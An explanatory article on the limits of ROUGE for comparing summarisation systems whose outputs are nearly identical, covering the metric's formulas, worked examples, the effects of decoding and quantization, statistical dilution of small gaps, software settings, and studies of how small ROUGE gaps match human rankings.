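# Why ROUGE fails to separate summarisation systems whose outputs are nearly identical, and what to use instead

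## ROUGE and the comparison of summarisation systems

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long text into a short one that keeps the main content. Most current systems are language models, which write a summary one word at a time. Researchers comparing two systems can rarely afford to pay people to read thousands of summaries, so they compute a score instead. For about twenty years the usual score has been ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which counts the words that a machine summary shares with a human-written one.

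Each system summarises every document in a fixed test set. A program scores each summary by comparing it with a reference summary, which is a human-written summary of the same document. The system's score is the average over all documents, and systems with higher averages rank higher. In the CNN/Daily Mail collection of about 300,000 English news articles, the references are the bullet-point highlights that accompany each article. Its development set has roughly 13,000 articles, so each system's score on that set is an average of roughly 13,000 individual scores.

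The ROUGE scores of competing systems are often close. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023), a review of 2,834 papers that used ROUGE, put the average difference between the top five CNN/Daily Mail systems at 0.50 points of ROUGE-1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Anyone choosing between two versions of a system needs to know whether half a point helps predict which summaries people would prefer, and that depends first on what ROUGE counts.

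### The three scores

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two summaries share and ROUGE-2 the pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each count yields three numbers:

- precision = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the machine summary
- recall = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference summary
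- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest shared sequence of words instead of the number of matching n-grams. Dividing that length by the number of words in the machine summary gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. If a word occurs more often in one text than in the other, only the smaller number of occurrences can count as matches.

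Take the reference "the council will close the old bridge for repairs", which has nine words and eight word pairs, and the machine summary "the old bridge will close for repairs", which has seven words and six pairs. On a scale of 0 to 1 the scores are:

| Score | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 7 words | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-2 | 4 pairs | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.57 |
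| ROUGE-L | 5 words in order | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0.63 |

All seven words of the machine summary occur in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is perfect. The four shared pairs are "the old", "old bridge", "will close" and "for repairs". One longest shared sequence is "the old bridge for repairs". It leaves out "will close" because those words come before "bridge" in the reference and after it in the machine summary.

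Average ROUGE scores on real data fall well inside the range from 0 to 1. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that a score of exactly 0 or 1 over a large dataset often indicates a programming error.

Precision falls when a summary includes material that the reference lacks, and recall falls when it omits material that the reference has. The original ROUGE was a recall measure. Recall alone rewards length, since a longer summary has more chances to match the reference's words, and F1 is now the standard. Grusky scored a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article and found that reporting recall instead of F1 raised its ROUGE-1 by 10.88 points.

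### Where ROUGE came from and why it stayed

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 and tested it on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly shared task sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. Participants' systems summarised the same documents to the same length, such as 100 words for one news story or for a set of stories about one hurricane. NIST's assessors wrote two to four reference summaries for each document or set, depending on the year.

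The assessors also graded the systems by hand. *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (Lin, 2004) describes how an assessor went through the human summary one unit (a sentence or clause) at a time, marked every part of the machine summary that shared content with that unit, and estimated from 0 to 1 how completely those parts expressed it. The coverage score was the number of marked units multiplied by the completeness, divided by the total number of units in the human summary. If an assessor marked six units out of ten at a completeness of 0.5, the score was 0.3. Both the human grade and ROUGE therefore measured agreement with a reference summary, not with the source document.

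Grading of this kind was slow and not perfectly consistent. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC would take over 3,000 hours. When assessors saw the same pair of single-document summaries again under a different system's name, they agreed with their earlier judgement about 82% of the time. A program that ran in minutes and always gave the same score for the same input was therefore appealing.

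In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed. They attribute the survival of such metrics to simplicity, low computing requirements, reproducibility and the ease of moving them to other languages. ROUGE also needs no trained model, so its users don't have to check a scoring model for blind spots. *Text summarization via global structure awareness* (2026) still describes ROUGE as the most widely adopted metric for summarisation, but adds human ratings because automatic scores cannot fully reflect linguistic quality.

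The same software with the same settings returns the same ROUGE score, but only 20% of the papers in Grusky's review gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation. Authors often don't report whether they used stemming, which strips word endings so that "repair" matches "repairs". Switching it on raised the copying baseline's ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points, more than three times the typical distance between leading systems. A half-point difference between scores from two papers may therefore come entirely from the software. The comparisons that matter most here avoid this problem because one team scores both versions of a system with the same program.

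### What decoding and compression change

Many comparisons pit two versions of one model against each other, and the versions commonly differ in decoding or in compression.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to choose the text. Suppose that after "the council will" a model gives "close" a probability of 0.7, "shut" 0.2 and "repair" 0.1. Greedy decoding chooses "close" because it is the most probable. Random sampling chooses each token in proportion to its probability, so it picks "close" seven times in ten. Raising a setting called temperature makes the less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Beam search keeps several partial sentences, extends each of them, and then chooses the sentence with the highest overall probability, so it may choose "shut" if a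 very probable continuation follows.

The model, its input and the way it assigns probabilities are the same under every decoding rule. When one token has nearly all the probability, as is normal in current models, every rule will almost always pick it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this concentration with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is defined as exp(H/N), where H is the entropy (total uncertainty) of the model's output and N is the output's length in tokens. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens at every step has a branching factor of 2, and a model that always gives one token all the probability has a branching factor of 1. Alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, cut the branching factor by two to five times overall,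 and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output.

Changing the decoding method leaves most of a summary's wording intact when both methods favour probable tokens, but can change much more of it when one samples at random. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used four models to generate one-sentence summaries of news stories and Reddit posts. Summaries from beam search and greedy decoding had an average similarity between 0.74 and 0.89, where 1 means identical. For BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise, the similarity between beam search and random sampling on news was only 0.35.

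Compression saves memory or time by altering the machinery instead of the choice rule. The most common form is quantization, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer digits. In the simplest version, a program divides the range between the smallest and largest weights in a group into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest level. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels lie 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Pruning deletes weights. Other methods keep the weights unchanged and either shrink the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, or cut words from the prompt before the model reads it.

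Mild compression slightly changes a model's token probabilities. If the probability of "close" falls from 0.70 to 0.68, greedy decoding still picks "close". The output changes only where two tokens were almost tied, although one changed token can then change the rest of the sentence. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 models the same chat prompts before and after quantization and used ROUGE to compare the answers. The larger models scored 70 on ROUGE-1 and 56 on ROUGE-L, while the smallest, with 8 billion weights, scored 62 and 46. The overlap is probably higher for summaries, which are constrained by a source text, than for these open-ended answers.

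### Similar texts and similar averages

Two systems may score 30.1 and 30.4 on ROUGE because their summaries are nearly identical, or because their summaries differ but happen to have similar average scores.

Different texts can easily get the same ROUGE score. Against the bridge reference above, "the council will close" and "old bridge for repairs" have no word in common, yet they get identical ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores because each reproduces four consecutive words of the reference. Averaging creates further ties, since a system that scores 20 on one document and 40 on another has the same mean as one that scores 40 and then 20. There is plenty of room for such differences, even among summaries written by people. When Casola and colleagues scored people's summaries against other people's summaries of the same text, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 across three datasets.

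These situations can look the same in a table of averages. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, ran fourteen decoding methods on the assistant model Llama2-7B-Chat, and on one news dataset twelve of them scored between 16.28 and 16.96 ROUGE-L. Given what Yang and colleagues found about assistant models, much of that agreement probably comes from shared wording, but the scores alone do not establish this. To check directly, one can score one system's output against the other's instead of against the reference, as Kurtić and colleagues did.

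The term "near-identical systems" properly applies to systems whose summaries share most of their wording. Their average ROUGE scores should be close, and any difference in quality comes from the few words that differ. Systems that word their summaries differently can also have close averages, yet differ greatly in quality on every document.

### Factual consistency, coverage and entailment

A few changed words can matter a great deal. To explain how, we need to separate two qualities that an overlap score mixes together. Factual consistency (or faithfulness) is whether the source document supports everything the summary says, and coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary keeps.

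Suppose the source reads: "The council voted on Monday to close the old bridge for repairs. The work will take six months." The summary "The council voted on Monday" is consistent with the source but covers almost none of it. "The council will close the old bridge for six weeks of repairs" covers nearly all of it but gets the duration wrong.

A summary can overlap heavily with its reference and still be inaccurate. Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, recalls a master's student who was puzzled to hear that a set of summaries with good ROUGE scores was deeply flawed and that many of them contained invented facts. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* gives an example about the Apollo 11 mission in which a wrong text that reuses the reference's phrases outscores a correct paraphrase. Ye and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that some human-written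 references contain claims the source does not support.

Checking consistency means going back to the source, and the logical relation involved is entailment. One text entails another when the second must be true if the first is. With the bridge story as the source, a summary sentence can stand in one of three relations to it:

- Entailed: "The old bridge will close." If the source is true, this has to be true.
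- Contradicted: "The old bridge will stay open during the repairs." If the source is true, this has to be false.
- Neutral: "The council will close the old bridge because a lorry damaged it." The source leaves this open.

A neutral sentence may be true, but it is not factually consistent with the source, because a reader could not have learned it there. Plausible invented details are usually neutral. The source should entail the summary, but the summary, being shorter, will hardly ever entail the source. An entailment score uses a trained model to judge whether the source entails the summary, so what "The council voted on Monday" leaves out should not lower its score.

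## Why overlap counts give close scores

Suppose a reference summary reads "the company cut 300 jobs in March" and two versions of a system each get one word different:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the firm cut 300 jobs in March" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 6/7 |
| B: "the company cut 900 jobs in March" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 6/7 |

All three texts have seven words and six word pairs, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. On a scale of 0 to 100, both summaries score 86 on ROUGE-1, 67 on ROUGE-2 and 86 on ROUGE-L. Summary A is true, but summary B gives three times the actual number of lost jobs.

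The tie follows from the formulas. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence removes one matching word and two matching word pairs, and shortens the longest shared sequence by one. The new word's meaning doesn't affect the calculation, so any other word that isn't in the reference would give the same scores in the same place. For example, "the union cut 300 jobs in March" scores exactly as well as summary A.

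Summaries with different word order can also tie. In *ROUGE*, the paper that introduced the metric, Lin compares "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" with the reference "police killed the gunman". Each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference, so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal although they disagree about who died. ROUGE-L scores them 75 and 50 because it depends on word order, but it also gives 50 to "the gunman police killed", which is closer in meaning to the reference than the second sentence is.

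Lin added variants to deal with such cases. ROUGE-S counts every pair of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, however far apart the words are, and it ranks the three gunman sentences sensibly. But it gives summaries A and B of the lost jobs the same score. A seven-word sentence has 21 ordered pairs and each word belongs to six of them, so changing one word leaves each summary with 15 matching pairs. ROUGE-W, which gives extra credit for unbroken runs of matching words, scores summary A higher because "cut 300 jobs in March" is a run of five. The difference comes only from the position of the changed word, and the false sentence about the union gets the same benefit.

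More references would help in some cases, because Lin's method scores the summary against each one and keeps the best result. If a second reference were "the firm cut 300 jobs in March", summary A would score 100 on ROUGE-1 and summary B would stay at 86. However, CNN/Daily Mail has one reference per article, and *References Matter* found that ROUGE rankings depend strongly on the choice of references.

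The longer a summary is, the less each word affects its score. *Get To The Point* (2017), a paper on a news summariser, reports that the average CNN/Daily Mail reference is 56 tokens long. If a machine summary is the same length, losing one matching word lowers that document's ROUGE-1 score by 1/56, or 1.8 points. Often a changed word has no effect, because swapping one unmatched word for another leaves ROUGE unchanged. The best version of the summariser scored 39.53 on ROUGE-1, so roughly six words in ten had no match in the reference. If a summary dates an event to Monday and the reference gives no day, changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" doesn't affect the score.

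### When a contradiction scores higher

A false sentence can also beat a true one. Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026), in *FactSim*, wrote seven variations on the sentence "The car is fast" and scored each against the original. Four of them show the problem, on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Sentence | Agrees with the original? | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | FactSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The car is quick" | yes | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
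| "The car is not slow" | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| "The car is slow" | no | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| "The car is not fast" | no | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

If the reference is "The car is fast", then "The car is not fast" contains all of its words and adds one, so its recall is perfect and its precision is 4/5. "The car is not slow" loses "fast" and adds two words that don't match. Adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence but lowers the score no more than adding any other extra word.

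BERTScore, a newer metric, can match synonyms because it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent words in context. Yet "slow" scored slightly higher than "quick", probably because opposites such as "fast" and "slow" occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. Matching similar words instead of identical ones therefore doesn't guarantee that a true sentence will score higher than a false one.

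Anghinoni and Sanchez designed their metric, FactSim, for summaries of product reviews. It uses GPT-4 to reduce each text to pairs of a thing and a one-word description, so that "The car is not slow" becomes (car, fast), and then compares the pairs' embeddings. A coverage score averages how closely each pair from the reviews matches the nearest pair from the summary, and a consistency score does the same for each pair from the summary. The final score combines the two as F1 combines recall and precision. All the true variations on the car sentence scored above all the false ones, but the gap between "quick" and "slow" was only 0.08, because the comparison still relies on embeddings.

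Anghinoni and Sanchez also tested FactSim on summaries of Yelp reviews by 14 systems. Its ranking of the systems correlated at 0.62 with human ratings of whether the sentiment was right, which is good, though an older metric, BARTScore, reached 0.77. The car sentences are invented and very short, so they show that contradictions can outscore true statements but don't show how often this happens in real summaries.

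### How averaging dilutes a difference

So far the comparisons have involved single sentences, whereas published scores are averages. When two versions of a system write the same summary for a document, the difference between their scores on that document is zero. If a share p of the summaries change, and the changed ones gain d points on average, the overall average moves by

p × d + (1 − p) × 0 = pd

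If two systems differ on a tenth of their summaries, and one scores an average of 2 ROUGE points higher on those, their overall scores differ by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points.

Whether anyone can detect a gap of 0.2 depends on how much the individual changes vary. Assume that they have a standard deviation of 10 points, as they would if half the changed summaries gained 12 points and the other half lost 8. Writing s for that standard deviation, the variance of the difference across all documents, including those with no change, is

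p(s² + d²) − (pd)² = 0.1 × (100 + 4) − 0.04 = 10.36

The standard deviation across all documents is the square root of this, about 3.2 points. Dividing it by the square root of the number of documents gives the standard error, which is how far the gap measured on a sample typically falls from the gap on an unlimited supply of similar documents.

| Documents | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
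|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.43 to 0.83 |
| 11,490 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

With 100 documents, it isn't clear which system has the higher score. The gap reaches twice its standard error at a little over 1,000 documents. With 11,490, the size of the CNN/Daily Mail test set, the gap is more than six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The 10-point figure is an assumption, but real data suggest it is reasonable. *Get To The Point* reported 95% intervals of at most ±0.25 for ROUGE scores on the full test set, which implies that a system's scores on individual documents have a standard deviation of up to about 14 points. If two systems' scores on the same document were unrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Changed summaries from near-identical systems still share much of their wording, so the standard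 deviation of their score differences should be well below 20. Using 5 points instead of 10 roughly halves both standard errors, but the gap is still undetectable on 100 documents and obvious on 11,490.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in machine translation. They measured how BLEU, a translation score also based on shared n-grams, changed when they swapped two systems' versions of a single sentence. Some swaps had no effect, and the effects of the rest were spread around an average. In four comparisons of English–German systems, only 9% to 19% of swaps had no effect, because the systems were quite different. The share should be far higher for a mildly compressed model and its original, so the dilution should be stronger.

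Card and colleagues were mainly concerned with statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. They estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one BLEU point. In the ROUGE example above, 100 documents give only about a 10% chance of detecting the gap. Card and colleagues also warn that small tests distort the results that do reach significance. With 100 documents, a gap must be at least 0.63 points to count as significant, three times the true gap. About one significant result in twenty would favour the wrong system.

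General advice on sample sizes can mislead when systems score this closely. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* gives a formula by which 246 examples are enough to measure an expected score of 80% to within 5 percentage points. That margin may be fine for describing one system, but it is 25 times the gap in the example.

Dilution explains close scores only when most summaries stay the same. Systems that write very different summaries can also have close averages. *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (Hong, Conroy and colleagues, 2014) compared systems that build summaries by selecting sentences from sets of news articles. The top six were within 0.58 points of each other on ROUGE-2, with no significant differences. Yet for any two of the leading systems, at most 17% of the sentences selected by either were selected by both. For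 ten of the article sets, annotators also marked which facts from the human summaries appeared in the output of four systems. Those systems conveyed different facts but about equally many, so in this case the close ROUGE scores did reflect similar coverage.

### Detectable gaps and meaningful gaps

A gap between two systems' ROUGE scores is detectable if it is too large to attribute to the choice of test documents, and meaningful if it corresponds to a difference in quality that readers would notice or care about. Adding test documents makes a gap easier to detect, but it doesn't make the summaries any more different.

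In a 56-word summary, one extra matching word adds 1.8 points, so an average gain of 2 points means roughly one more shared word in each changed summary. The overall gap of 0.2 points is about one extra shared word in every nine summaries, and the half-point gap that Grusky found between leading CNN/Daily Mail systems is about one in every three or four. A test on 11,490 documents can establish with high confidence that this difference is real, but the average is the same whether the extra match came from writing "company" instead of "firm" or "300" instead of "900".

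Serious errors can therefore barely change the score. Suppose compression makes a model get one number wrong in 5% of its summaries, and each wrong number loses one match, which lowers that summary's ROUGE-1 by 1.8 points. The average score then falls by 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09 points. Any news publisher would care about a new factual error in one summary out of twenty, but writing "firm" for "company" equally often would lower ROUGE-1 by the same amount.

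In machine translation, researchers have measured how large a gap must be before people tend to agree with it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, scored pairs of systems on samples of increasing size. The gap between two systems stayed roughly constant as the sample grew, while the p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the systems were really equal) kept falling. They then used human judgements of 6,530 pairs of systems to estimate how often people preferred the system with the higher score:

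| BLEU gap | Estimated agreement with human judgement |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 55% |
| 1.39 | 70% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

No BLEU gap reached 90%. A gap of half a point was little better than chance, and a larger test set would not have changed that. ROUGE is a different score for a different task, so these thresholds don't apply to it, but the method would work for any metric.

Kocmi and colleagues found that people agreed with a gap of two BLEU points about 90% of the time when both systems came from the same team, one being a baseline and the other an improved version of it, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. They suggest that related systems are easier to compare because differences of style don't get in the way. This is a point in favour of using ROUGE on two versions of one model. But two points is a large gap for near-identical systems, and a compressed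 model isn't an attempt at improvement, so the changes in its output may be of a different kind.

A second defence of automatic metrics is that human ratings are noisy too. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) found that BERTScore detected a significant difference in over half of the system pairs where human ratings did not. It concludes that metrics may be the only evidence when systems are very similar. Human studies are often too small. Card and colleagues estimated that the most common design, with three people rating each of 100 items, typically has less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. If such a study finds no human preference, that doesn't prove a ROUGE gap is meaningless. But low noise is only useful if the metric responds to the right thing, and ROUGE gives the two summaries about lost jobs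 the same score on every run.

### What no metric can avoid

Any metric computed only from the texts, including an entailment score, must give identical scores to identical summaries of the same document. Averaging also dilutes differences in entailment scores as it does in ROUGE scores. If a tenth of the summaries change, the average score moves by a tenth of the average change among those summaries.

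An entailment score can do better than ROUGE only by reacting more strongly to the changes that matter. Consider again the compressed model that introduces a wrong number into 5% of its summaries, and suppose that all of them were accurate before. If a perfect checker gave 100 to every summary entailed by its source and 0 to every other, its average score would fall by 5 points, while ROUGE-1 would fall by 0.09. If the model had only replaced "company" with "firm", the perfect checker's score would correctly stay the same. Real checkers make mistakes, which shrink the average change and add noise.

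Leaving out the unchanged summaries raises the average gain but adds no evidence. In the earlier example, only ten of the 100 summaries changed. The average gain is 0.2 points over all 100 and 2 points over those ten, but the standard error also rises from 0.32 to 3.2 points, so the result is just as uncertain. Paired significance tests use the same document-by-document differences, so they don't solve this problem either.

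### Software and settings

The size of a ROUGE gap also depends on the program that calculates it. Grusky showed that stemming alone can change a score by more than the usual gap between leading systems, and other settings have caused even larger shifts. Hong and colleagues found that the ROUGE-1 recall of CLASSY 04, the best official entry in the 2004 DUC evaluation, had been reported in the literature as 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8. Researchers had made different choices about stemming, whether to count function words such as "the", and whether to cut summaries off at 100 words or 665 bytes. When Hong and colleagues scored CLASSY 04 and six later systems with the same settings, all seven fell between 37.2 and 39.8.

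Some of these choices are hidden in a package's defaults. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating descriptions of cited scientific papers, found while rebuilding earlier systems that switching packages alone substantially raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The package files2rouge applies stemming by default, but the Hugging Face version does not.

ROUGE-L scores depend on how the program splits text into sentences. For summaries of several sentences, Lin's method compares each reference sentence in turn with every sentence of the machine summary and combines the matching word sequences. Suppose the reference is "The bridge will close. Repairs take six months." and the machine summary has the same two sentences in reverse order. With sentence splitting, each reference sentence has a complete match and the score is 100. If the program treats each text as one string of words, the longest shared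 sequence is only four of the eight words, and the score is 50. A program that puts sentence boundaries in the wrong places can give a score between the two.

Published scores are therefore hard to reproduce. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) reports an attempt to reproduce published results with publicly released models. The new scores ranged from 5 points worse to 3 points better, and only one came within half a point of the original. Differences in data filtering may explain part of the discrepancy, but the study also points to the many competing versions of ROUGE. It names its own package and version (rouge-score 0.1.2) and its German stemmer, the minimum another team would need to repeat the calculation.

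Scoring both systems with the same program removes any shift that affects them equally, but the gap between them can still depend on the settings. Without stemming, the summaries "police kill the gunman" and "police shot the gunman" both score 75 on ROUGE-1 against Lin's reference, "police killed the gunman". With stemming, "kill" matches "killed", so the first summary scores 100 while the second still scores 75. In a test set of 11,490 summaries of 56 words each, one extra match like this in about 1,300 of them (one in nine) would be enough to create or erase a gap of 0.2 points.

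## How well small ROUGE gaps match human rankings

To learn whether half a ROUGE point matters to readers, researchers ask people to judge summaries from many systems and compare the resulting ranking with ROUGE's. The two rankings have usually shown moderate to good agreement overall. But most pairs of systems in these studies had widely different ROUGE scores, and among pairs with close scores there is almost no agreement.

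### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A study of this kind averages the human scores for each system, averages the ROUGE scores in the same way, and measures how well the two sets of averages agree. Researchers call the result the system-level correlation. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether people and the metric put the same one first. If they agree on P pairs and disagree on Q pairs, then

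τ = (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q)

Suppose four systems have these averages:

| System | Human rating (1 to 5) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 44.1 |
| B | 4.0 | 40.2 |
| C | 3.9 | 40.5 |
| D | 3.1 | 36.0 |

Four systems make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them and disagree only about B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A tau of 1 means the same order throughout, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means agreement on half the pairs, as one would expect from tossing coins. When there are no ties, the share of pairs on which the rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2, or 83% here. (A variant called tau-b corrects for ties, which are rare among averages.)

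ROUGE-1 ranks five of the six system pairs in the same order as the human judges, which gives a tau of 0.67. Those five pairs are all more than 3.5 ROUGE points apart. The pair it gets wrong, B and C, is the only one within half a point, so the overall tau doesn't help someone choose between them.

### The early tests

The most informative early study of small gaps is *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization* (Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues, 2012), published eight years after Lin's own tests on DUC data. It used four years of data from DUC's successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), in which 43 to 58 systems competed each year. NIST's assessors had judged the summaries in two ways. The Pyramid score measures how much of the important content a machine summary captures, giving more weight to facts that several reference summaries mention. Responsiveness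 is a direct rating of how well the summary meets a stated need for information.

ROUGE-2 and the Pyramid score ranked the same system higher in 89% of pairs, and ROUGE-2 and responsiveness did so in 83%. The authors called their findings encouraging. But when two systems were less than 1.3 ROUGE-2 points apart, ROUGE-2 ranked the wrong one higher about half the time, and when they were more than 4 points apart, it was always right. These thresholds come from fixed-length summaries with four references per topic, so they don't transfer directly to CNN/Daily Mail. Still, ROUGE-2's unreliability at small gaps was visible ten years before anyone measured it on modern systems.

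Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the best TAC systems had become baselines for newer work, so nobody knew whether metrics validated on them still worked on better summaries. No human judgements of better summaries existed for the TAC data, so Peyrard compared metrics with each other. A search program assembled about 160,000 summaries from source sentences, including many with very high scores. Over the whole range of scores, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L ranked summaries of the same topic similarly, with a tau of 0.71. Among the summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, tau fell to −0.19.

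Peyrard concluded that metrics diverge when summaries are good. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with each document's scores divided into three equal ranges. On CNN/Daily Mail, the tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.70 over all summaries, but only 0.32 in the bottom third, 0.41 in the middle and 0.36 at the top. The metrics therefore disagreed about bad summaries at least as much as about good ones. They disagreed whenever the scores were close, perhaps because the summaries were similar. Peyrard had considered this explanation and rejected it because the high-scoring range was about as wide as the range of the old TAC summaries, but equal thirds are a more direct test. Neither experiment involved human judges. If people prefer one summary in a pair and two metrics disagree about which is better, at least one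 metric is wrong, but only human ratings can show which.

### Human judgements of newer systems

Two teams collected such ratings in 2020, both for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three experts to rate the output of 16 systems from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). They also hired crowd workers, whose ratings barely correlated with the experts'. The experts reached an acceptable level of agreement only after a second round, in which they reconsidered scores that were far from the others'.

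The other dataset, REALSumm, covers 25 systems and uses a narrower definition of quality. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) split each reference summary into short statements, about ten on average, and asked four crowd workers which statements a reader could infer from each machine summary. One reference about a football match yielded 13 statements. The summary by BART, one of the systems, conveyed seven of them, including the 6–1 score, but left out that the winners had reached the semi-finals. This kind of score measures how much of the reference a summary covers, so an invented sentence would not lower it. Because the human score and ROUGE are based on the same reference, REALSumm is probably the easier test for ROUGE.

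On REALSumm, ROUGE-2 agreed with human judgments better than the seven other metrics did, including BERTScore. But when Bhandari and colleagues kept only the few best systems, including both those that copy whole sentences and those that write their own, every metric's correlation with human judgments fell, in some cases below zero. ROUGE-2 still correlated well when they compared only systems that write their own sentences.

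In SummEval, agreement depended on which quality the experts were rating. These are the values of tau, calculated with eleven references per article:

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 match human ratings best on factual consistency, which is odd because ROUGE never uses the source. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. Most of these systems copied long passages from the article, and copied text is nearly always consistent with its source. The length of the copied passages, which is measured without the reference, correlated with the consistency ratings at a tau of 0.65. ROUGE's correlation with consistency may therefore disappear among systems that copy equally often, as two versions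 of one model are likely to do.

The SummEval results also include a striking near-tie. LEAD-3 copies the first three sentences of the article, while Improve-abs was an early neural system trained to use new wording:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD-3 | 39.94 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Improve-abs | 39.85 | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

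LEAD-3 and Improve-abs are 0.09 points apart on ROUGE-1, but the experts rated LEAD-3 higher by about one point or more on every quality. Improve-abs even scores higher on ROUGE-L, 37.30 to 36.06.

### Pairs less than half a point apart

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, used both datasets to test ROUGE on gaps of the size that researchers report. To find that size, they surveyed 23 summarisation papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed a new system and tested it on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models in each paper were 0.49 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, almost exactly the figure that Grusky found by a different method. The gap was under half a point in 12 of the 23 papers.

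Deutsch and colleagues then changed the usual calculation in two ways. First, they computed the automatic scores on the full test set of 11,490 articles, as researchers normally do when reporting ROUGE. Earlier studies had used only the 100 articles with human ratings. Using the full set removed about 99% of the variance that comes from the choice of articles. Second, they calculated tau only for pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by less than a chosen amount. For the human scores, they used the relevance rating from SummEval and the share of statements conveyed from REALSumm.

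| Dataset | Possible pairs | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs under 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 120 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 300 | 0.73 | 0.0 |

Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 matched the human ranking about 73% of the time on SummEval and 87% on REALSumm. For pairs less than half a ROUGE point apart, it matched only 54% and 50% of the time. Results for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L were similar, and some correlations for close pairs were negative. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that ROUGE's moderately good reputation came from an easy test, in which most of its agreement with human rankings came from systems 5 or 10 points apart.

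Newer metrics also did worse on close pairs. BERTScore, which matches each word to the word in the other text with the most similar embedding, had a tau of 0.77 over all SummEval pairs, far higher than ROUGE-1's. On the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores, its tau was 0.42, which means it agreed with the human rankings on about 71% of them. That is still better than chance, and better than ROUGE-1 did on its own closest fifth.

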